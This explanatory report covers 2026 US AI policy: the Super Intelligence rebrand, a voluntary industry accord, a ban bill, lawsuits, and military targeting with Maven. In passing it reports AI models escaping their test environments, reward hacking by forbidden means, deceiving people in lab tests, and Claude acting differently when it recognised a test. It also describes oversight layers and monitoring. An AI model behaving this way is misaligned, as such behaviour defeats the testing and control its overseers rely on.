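*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The text does not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". Much of the rest concerns ordinary computer security, including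 a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws and help for rural hospitals and community banks.

Company leaders had more influence on this order than people who warn about extinction. In late May, Trump invited AI executives to the signing of an earlier draft, then cancelled the event after Musk, Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, campaigned against the draft overnight. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Sacks dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". Axios calls that draft stricter than the signed order, while Lennett considers the two nearly identical and notes that both ruled out compulsory licensing. The clearest change was that the period of government access fell from 90 days to 30.

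Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, worried instead that officials would use a supposedly voluntary arrangement to gain more and more control over AI. Both complaints are plausible, because a company may refuse to take part, but one that sells to the government has good reasons to agree.

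### Congress after Coxon's posts

Three days after the posts, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, shared Coxon's warning and mocked the companies for racing to build killing machines. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for AI, said his party was preparing legislation too. He argued that Congress could not pretend the technology did not exist and should set guardrails.

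刘 (2026) reported both senators' replies in *研究人员语出惊人，业内同僚加以论证，多位美国议员回应“AI失控”言论*, an article for the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. The article also strengthened Coxon's warning by reporting that he said AI developers believe the technology will kill everyone before 2030, when he had written "could".

Sanders went much further than Cruz. On 23 September, he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The ban would cover AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Companies would also have to pause developing advanced AI until the new department had issued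 safety rules. They would then have to submit their plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* adds that offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Sanders drew his main argument from the warnings. He said that if the industry's leaders acknowledge they are losing control, letting them make their products more advanced is irresponsible. Some people in the industry objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the government to seek such an agreement but could not guarantee one. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a sympathetic campaigner, praised the sponsors but wanted something "more measured". In early December, Sanders called AI a "national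 emergency" and was still asking Congress for the ban.

### From "hoax" to official name

Trump at first dismissed the danger. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) reported on 11 September that he was largely brushing off the concerns. Three days later he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026).

Trump repeated the charge at the UN General Assembly on 22 September and compared AI warnings to warnings about climate change. In the same speech he announced that US documents would use "super intelligence" because the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". In *Trump orders AI rebrand as "super intelligence"*, Walker (2026) could not establish whether he was referring to the existing idea of superintelligence. Trump said of the technology, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

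The renaming looks like promotion. Trump had started looking for a new name amid protests over data centres and worries about jobs, and advisers had told him that distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterm elections. He also wanted to present AI as a race with China that the United States was winning. The warnings probably contributed only indirectly, by adding to the bad publicity that a new name might counter.

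Trump polled his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform. According to Walker, "superior intelligence" won at least one poll. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a poll in which "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes.

On 29 September, Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term. The White House published a *Fact Sheet* (2026) with the order, and Stanciuc reports the White House's argument that the old term implies the tools merely copy human thinking.

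Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the reasons given in the order, mainly that the best models no longer just copy or automate "discrete aspects of human intelligence" but help people achieve things that used to be impossible. But the order defines "Super Intelligence" as everything that already counts as AI under US law, which includes any machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That definition covers far more than frontier systems, including spam filters and software that recommends films.

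The old legal wording also refers to "human-defined objectives". People who warn about superintelligence doubt that an advanced system would keep to the objectives people gave it.

### The 60-day deadline

The order could still lead to a change in the law. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence and to consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. The law firm Wiley expects any new definition to affect laws such as the CHIPS and Science Act and the authorisations for federal research and standards (*Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, 2026).

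The deadline was 28 November. Kratsios may have submitted a draft privately, but there seems to have been no public announcement of one by early December. On 6 December, Giella still gave the old statutory wording as the definition.

If Kratsios defines Super Intelligence as broadly as AI, federal law will call ordinary software by a term that most researchers use for a hypothetical machine. But if he limits the term to systems that surpass people, it will exclude most of what agencies now call Super Intelligence.

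### The accord and the task force

On the day he signed the renaming order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The page with their signatures belongs to the accord, though Stanciuc presents it as part of the renaming order, so it is not evidence that the executives support the new name.

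The signers agreed that companies with frontier models should have four layers of checks:

- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator
- A committee of the company's board that receives their reports and makes sure problems are fixed

Recent incidents strongly influenced the accord. It includes a commitment to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases, including four from Anthropic, in which models went beyond their test environments. An internal team to check the controls might also have helped before the July break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI had software for monitoring agents but did not use it on the test involved.

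The companies have no legal duty to do any of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, "almost like a constitution". He told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance also praised working with the companies rather than regulating them. The signers accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

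On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members, which suggests that the White House sees AI largely as a matter of security and economics. Trump had called for an "AI Force" in September, before the new name became official. Giella credits Clayton's group with new guidance on compliance, but the Justice Department published that guidance and appears to have its own Super Intelligence task force.

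Trump's tone softened in November. He said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). On 4 December he said of AI, "Sometimes it might be too super." His policy changed much less, since both the June order and the accord were still voluntary for companies.

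### One term for two things

Federal agencies have mostly complied with the renaming, and the Pentagon has renamed an office, but old and new terms now appear side by side. Giella found that the State Department described Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but used "AI" four times further down the page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects on one list had "AI" in their names.

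Some politicians refuse to use the new term. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that had reached or was close to "the high bar of super intelligence". Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy".

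The new name is mainly a nuisance for companies. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey points out that they may see "SI" in federal documents while state laws, contracts and their own policies still say "AI". The two terms may mean the same systems in one document and different ones in another. A lawyer can usually solve this by defining the term at the start of a contract.

Public debate has no such definitions. When campaigners say that governments should ban superintelligence, they mean a machine that does not exist. Someone who knows the word from federal websites could think they want to ban software that hospitals use every day. Conversely, an official who says that Super Intelligence is already helping hospitals could lead people to believe that machines far more capable than humans exist and have proved safe. Listeners cannot hear the capital letters and space that distinguish "Super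 Intelligence" from "superintelligence", and journalists do not always keep them in print. Roll Call wrote Trump's spoken term as one word, as did Newsweek in the headline of Giella's article.

Pollsters who ask about a ban on superintelligence now have to explain which kind they mean. Researchers who count how often officials use the word will find a steep rise after September 2026, but that rise does not measure how worried officials are.

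Sanders and Casar define superintelligence in their bill, so a court would probably not apply the term to ordinary software such as a spam filter. But if Congress passed the bill and also accepted a broad definition of "Super Intelligence" from Kratsios, federal law would use the same term, with different definitions, for the technology it banned and the research it funded.

### Britain, the United Nations and Paris

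British politicians were discussing superintelligence before the events of 2026. The *Guardian* reported in *Scores of UK parliamentarians join call to regulate most powerful AI systems* (December 2025) that more than 100 politicians, including members of both houses of Parliament, wanted binding rules for the most powerful AI. Their statement, which had no legal force, described superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security. The non-profit Control AI organised the campaign, which shows that warnings and lobbying could persuade legislators without a dramatic incident.

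On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). The United States, which has the leading AI companies, is an obstacle. In September, Trump had told the General Assembly that the country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and Kratsios had argued in the Security Council against new international structures that could hold back innovation.

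On 9 November, a smaller group of six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could still help companies avoid repeating each other's accidents.

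### The lawsuits

Campaigners who could not get a ban from Congress went to court. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026).

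Four days later, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

The state's case concerns an attack that has already happened, so a court can examine what OpenAI's staff knew, which protections they left out and whom the attack harmed. The non-profits have to persuade a court to stop work because of a future danger that the developers themselves describe as uncertain. Their suit could also lead other executives to stop warning the public if lawyers use executives' warnings against them.

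### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026).

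A series of limits would avoid one weakness of the 2025 call for a ban, whose signers did not say what separates superintelligence from the next frontier model. But the companies would need a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. If p1, p2 and so on are the probabilities it gave to the n words that actually followed, then:

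perplexity = (1 / (p1 × p2 × … × pn))^(1/n)

Suppose the model gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1, so lower is better, and a limit on ability would presumably be a figure that models must not fall below.

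Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and nobody has to write and mark difficult tasks. It can also keep improving after models have solved nearly every problem in a benchmark.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. A company might make a model worse at predicting the chosen texts without making it worse at hacking. Language models also surpassed people at predicting the next word years ago, when they were still poor at most professional work, so a large lead on this measure need not mean a large lead in anything else.

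Kaplan's most worrying objection is that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity mainly reflects pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes later and can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions, so a company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable by doing more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models learned to seek high scores by forbidden means during this stage, so a limit meant to keep AI under control could encourage the training that has caused some of the worst trouble so far.

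### Measured ability or a word in the law

Governments and companies have now tried or proposed several ways of deciding which AI systems need special treatment.

| Measure | What triggers it | What follows | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Computing used in training | Reports to the government | Yes, until Trump cancelled it |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Hacking ability in classified tests | Early access for the government | No |
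| White House accord, September 2026 | Training or deploying frontier models | Four layers of checks | No |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence or its "precursor characteristics" | A ban | Yes, if Congress passes it |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | Ability compared with people's, perhaps by perplexity | Proof of safeguards before going further | Only if companies agree |

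A rule based on measured ability lets officials act before a model causes harm, without having to decide whether the model is "superintelligent". But it works only for abilities that somebody tests. Under the June order, for example, a model that could design a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. The NSA's tests are classified, so outsiders cannot check them. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Claude did in the blackmail experiments. Testers also have to keep replacing benchmarks as models master them.

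A ban on superintelligence covers dangers that nobody has thought to test for, but its wording is hard to apply. No one can safely test whether a system is "capable of destroying humanity". It is easier to study whether a system exceeds human cognition across domains, but models with uneven abilities, like today's, could become very dangerous long before they meet that standard.

Sanders and Casar partly solve this problem by also banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Testers can measure all of these, so this part of the bill regulates ability. The difficulty is deciding how much of each ability should trigger the ban. Present models have deceived people in laboratory tests, and even a chatbot that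 bluffs in a card game is deceiving its opponent. Officials might ban models that millions of people use if they read the bill literally, or never apply it if they read it loosely. The bill would work better if it specified a test and a score for each characteristic.

### The case that the framing misdirects policy

David Litt argues in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters* (2026) that the language around AI already puts far too much emphasis on intelligence and "far too little on artifice". His point applies to the warnings as well as to the renaming. Officials who think of AI as a superior mind may trust it with decisions it makes badly. They may also neglect the harm AI already does, as Branko Marcetic complained in *Jacobin*.

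The idea of a race can also do damage. If whoever builds superintelligence first wins everything, as Trump suggested at the UN, any safety rule that slows development seems to help China. He used this argument in May, when he shelved the first draft of the June order because he did not want a "blocker" to the American lead.

People who warn about superintelligence can reply that they are not to blame for Trump's policy, because he adopted their term but rejected their warning. They can also point out that laws on present harms would not stop a company from building something much more dangerous, and that legislators would have to prohibit superintelligence before it existed because afterwards it might be too late. The warnings also got results in Congress, where Cruz, a Republican, promised legislation even while a Republican president was largely dismissing the danger.

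The events of 2026 partly support the critics. Trump's June order followed evidence of what models could do, and the accord drew on incidents in which models had gone beyond their tests. Where either document used the term "Super Intelligence", replacing it with "AI" would not have changed what companies were supposed to do. But the bill from Sanders and Casar depends on the idea, because its main purpose is to stop companies from building superintelligence, which several of them openly say they want to build.

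## How the language of superintelligence shapes military AI

The US armed forces already use AI to help choose targets. Their main tool is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven is a decision-support system, meaning it sorts data and proposes targets or plans for people to approve. In November 2026 the Pentagon office responsible for Maven became the Super Intelligence Office, but the software stayed the same.

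### How Maven turns sensor data into targets

Project Maven began in 2017, when the Pentagon had more drone video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over. CSIS, a Washington think tank, traces the data from sensor to strike in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, drawing partly on unpublished Palantir documents. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) adds details about how commanders rank targets and respond to damage reports.

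| Stage | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted communications on one map | Direct the sensors |
| Detecting | Marks possible targets with a yellow box | Confirm or correct the labels |
| Ranking | Summarises documents and lists targets by type or importance | Decide which targets to pursue |
| Planning | Compares available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike | Choose a weapon |
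| Striking | Passes on the order | Give the order |
| Assessing | Reviews damage reports and produces a new list | Judge the result |

Before Maven, staff moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. Now an officer can do everything in one program. In an exercise series in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting unit of more than 2,000. CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up decisions without reducing the quality of judgement, but its figures measure speed and staffing, not accuracy.

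Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. Defense One (2026) warns against treating Maven as a version of Claude, which is only one component. Reports differ on what Claude does there. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says it scans and summarises documents, while Air Force Times reports that it ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. If it drafts these justifications, an officer with little time may be reading a machine-written argument for the strike.

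### 13,000 targets in 38 days

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, first publicly linked Maven to particular strikes in February 2024. According to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, US forces had hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck after 38 days, or about 340 a day.

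Stanley credits Maven with helping to make this possible. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes him calling the result "magic on the battlefield". The number of Maven users also doubled, from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that several armies have used AI in targeting for years, but that the scale and pace in Iran seemed new.

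The figure of 13,000 counts the targets that US forces struck with Maven's help, not the number Maven found. Many of Iran's military sites don't move, and Albergotti's sources say the United States had compiled lists of such sites over decades. AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. Many people worked in parallel and could have reviewed fixed targets long before the war, so 1,000 strikes in a day does not mean that somebody approved a new target every 86 seconds.

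The Pentagon has published none of the figures needed to judge how closely people checked Maven's proposals: how many they rejected, how long they spent on each and how many turned out to be wrong. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) said in March that it was unclear exactly how US forces were using Maven in Iran. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, says that many claims about how well military AI works remain untested.

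The count is also a poor measure of military success. Maven can help an army hit more targets in a day, but it can't determine whether hitting them will end the war. By July, Central Command's leader had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, argues in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

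### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from 156 to 175, and most of the dead were children. US officials have told several news outlets that American forces were responsible. Within two weeks, more than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had checked that identification.

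The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and was part of the compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the *Los Angeles Times*' reporting on the investigation. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool wasn't connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the site several times, but no one updated the entry. Commanders could also have used an extra check on the underlying intelligence, called target vetting, but it remains unclear whether they did.

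Former officials told Albergotti that people were to blame, not AI. They said the base was on an old list that people had drawn up, and that reviewers missed changes in satellite images that a computer comparing old and new pictures might have caught. An internet search would also have found the school, which had its own website. According to Klare, however, Central Command's preliminary assessment found that the site had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. In late November, O'Connor still listed "over-reliance on AI" among the reported causes, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

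The stale database entry is the best-supported part of the story. It shows how a decision-support system can contribute to a disaster without malfunctioning, because it quickly processes whatever data people give it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes this argument and calls it too narrow to ask only whether the AI mistook a school for a base. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster.

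Such mistakes are older than Maven. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) recalls US strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. But the Pentagon had also weakened its protections for civilians. Air Force Times cites a report that in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one.

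### Accuracy and the time to check

The best public figures on Maven's accuracy are old. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed Maven identifying objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures measure image labeling, so they do not mean that 40 percent of strikes hit the wrong target. According to all the accounts CSIS has seen, the software has since improved.

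In a 2021 Air Force experiment, a targeting program was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but rated its confidence at 90 percent. Reviewers who are short of time may focus on the proposals that a program marks as doubtful. Had they done so here, they would have approved many of its mistakes.

A simple formula shows why review matters so much as the number of proposals grows:

wrong targets approved = N × e × (1 − c)

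The number of wrong targets that staff approve depends on how many target proposals they review, what share are wrong, and what share of the wrong ones they catch. Suppose staff review 1,000 proposals, of which 5 percent are wrong, and catch 90 percent of the wrong ones. They then approve five wrong targets. If a faster system gives the same staff 10,000 proposals and they have time to catch only half of the wrong ones, they approve 250, which is fifty times as many errors from ten times as many proposals. Even if the new system made half as many mistakes per proposal, staff would approve 125 wrong targets.

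These numbers are invented, but people who study such systems worry about this fall in c. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it properly. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that human approval could become "a mere formality". Jack Shanahan, the general who first led Project Maven, also sees a risk that people will cut reviews short. No public evidence shows how often this happened in Iran.

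### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Maven does not, since a person has to order each strike. This difference matters in law and for deciding what went wrong, but press reports that "AI bombed Iran" blur it. If an autonomous weapon hits a school, investigators have to ask why someone released it there. When a crew hits a school that Maven proposed, investigators also have to ask why the officers who approved the target thought it was a base.

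Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company whose semi-autonomous drones fly at the front, told Air Force Times that an operator always gives the final command, to avoid hitting civilians. Automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets there because the rest are camouflaged. Even so, he wants drones to rely less and less on operators.

The Pentagon is moving in the same direction with software. Its AI office, then called the CDAO, planned to deploy the first "targeting agents" within a year, according to a page by the office. A system still counts as decision support if one agent proposes targets, another checks them, and an officer approves a batch with a single click. But that approval would do little to prevent mistakes, so the legal category alone is a weak guide to how much control people have.

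### A new name and an old mission

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Department of War Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, following the president's order on terminology. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes Stanley as saying that the office would "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence". The office also got a logo and a new web address, while its programmes, contracts and partnerships continue "uninterrupted".

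*What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts called the new term "more aspirational than accurate". The term did not change the Maven software, which had the same weaknesses on 14 November as it had the day before.

Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's redesigned website names only Stanley and the deputy, while earlier versions had listed other officials. Spokespeople would not confirm who was in charge of Maven. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that this "isn't a minor detail". The Minab strike shows why this matters, because someone must be responsible for connecting databases and fixing faults.

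### The "AI-first" plans and the June memorandum

The plans behind the slogans are mostly practical. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy with seven priority projects. None of them needs superintelligence, as they are described in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*. One gives secure chatbots to the Pentagon's three million personnel. Others cover drone swarms, simulations, office work and turning intelligence into new weapons "in hours not years". Another, the Agent Network, is for AI agents that help with everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

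The language is much more sweeping. Hegseth said the Pentagon had been running "a peacetime science fair" while its enemies ran an arms race. Stanley wanted the department to be "AI-first", not just to prefer AI (GovCIO's *DOW Restructures AI Enterprise to Accelerate Battlefield Innovation* reports the speech). After the renaming, the goal became an "SI-First" military. A slogan like this encourages staff to use AI before asking whether it suits the job, though Stanley also told them to match the technology to the problem.

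On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence agencies, replacing one from the Biden administration. The White House says the memorandum directs agencies to adopt the best models quickly, from several suppliers, and to ensure their systems are "robust, steerable, controllable". It makes commanders accountable and orders a new directive on autonomous weapons. The existing directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not a person's approval for every attack.

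Commentators disagree about the memorandum's direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption, and EPIC, a privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, considers it more cautious than Trump's earlier policy. They disagree partly because they are making different comparisons, as the memorandum requires less caution than Biden's did but more than Trump's policy did in his first months in office. Its effect on weapons will depend on the new directive, which Crowell & Moring, a law firm, thinks could radically change the American approach (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

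### The argument for getting there first

A more serious argument about an AI race than Hegseth's is that superintelligence, if anyone built it, might invent weapons, break into an enemy's networks or find its hidden submarines. The first country to have it might then gain a lead that no rival could ever close. Each government therefore has reason to hurry and to fear rivals that do.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned against a crash programme to build superintelligence first, because they expected rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance. The sabotage could range from covert hacking to missile strikes on data centres. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argued that it could keep the peace if governments made their red lines clear, built data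 centres away from cities and allowed some inspection. They also wanted to keep advanced chips and dangerous models from terrorists.

A small calculation shows what such deterrence requires. Let q be the chance that a rival's project will give it decisive power, s the chance that sabotage will stop the project, L the loss from being dominated and C the cost of the conflict that sabotage may start. Attacking is worthwhile if:

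s × q × L > C

If L is ten times C and sabotage works half the time, a government should attack once q exceeds 20 percent. But nobody knows how to estimate q to within a factor of several, so a government could start a needless war by overestimating it or wait too long by underestimating it.

Critics have focused on this uncertainty. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may not be able to see how close a rival is. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but a company's training run looks much the same whether it will produce a slightly better chatbot or something far more dangerous. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas a saboteur has to strike before the other side has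 attacked anyone. Software copied to other sites would also survive the loss of a data centre.

"Superintelligence Strategy" is right that states will be tempted to sabotage rival AI projects whether or not anyone writes a doctrine about it. Its hope that the situation will be stable is less convincing, and official language could make it slightly less stable. Chinese intelligence analysts surely know that "Super Intelligence" in an American press release can mean a scheduling tool. But if Washington ever wanted to assure its rivals that it was not building superintelligence, funding an office of that name could make the assurance harder to believe.

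Another RAND paper, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, is more useful for planning because it does not assume that the first country to build AGI wins. Mitre and Predd list a sudden "wonder weapon", a slower shift in the balance of power, amateurs who can make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability while countries pursue AGI. A policy that reduces one of these dangers can worsen another. Racing to build AGI may help against a wonder weapon but increase instability, and sharing models widely may strengthen an economy but help amateurs build weapons.

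In the defence act for 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee under the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI, follow what rivals are doing, and propose policies on adoption, risk and human control. It has to report to Congress by 31 January 2027. "Advanced" AI in its remit means hypothetical systems, as it does among researchers, whereas the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office deals with existing ones.

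### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Early in 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over who decides how the armed forces may use present AI models. Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. CSIS reports that the Pentagon wanted to remove both restrictions and allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused.

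In a public statement in February, Dario Amodei said that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. He did not object to such weapons on principle and thought they might one day be needed for defence. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up. The government can already buy records of people's movements and browsing, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

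The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. But it insisted that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. When the two sides failed to agree, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation that requires military contractors to remove Claude from their work for the Pentagon. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. The war with Iran began the next day, with Claude still running inside Maven.

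Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, a letter urging their companies to keep the same limits. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their complaint that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". The fear was reasonable, since OpenAI, Google and SpaceX all reached agreements to supply classified networks, and by May the Pentagon had deals with eight companies.

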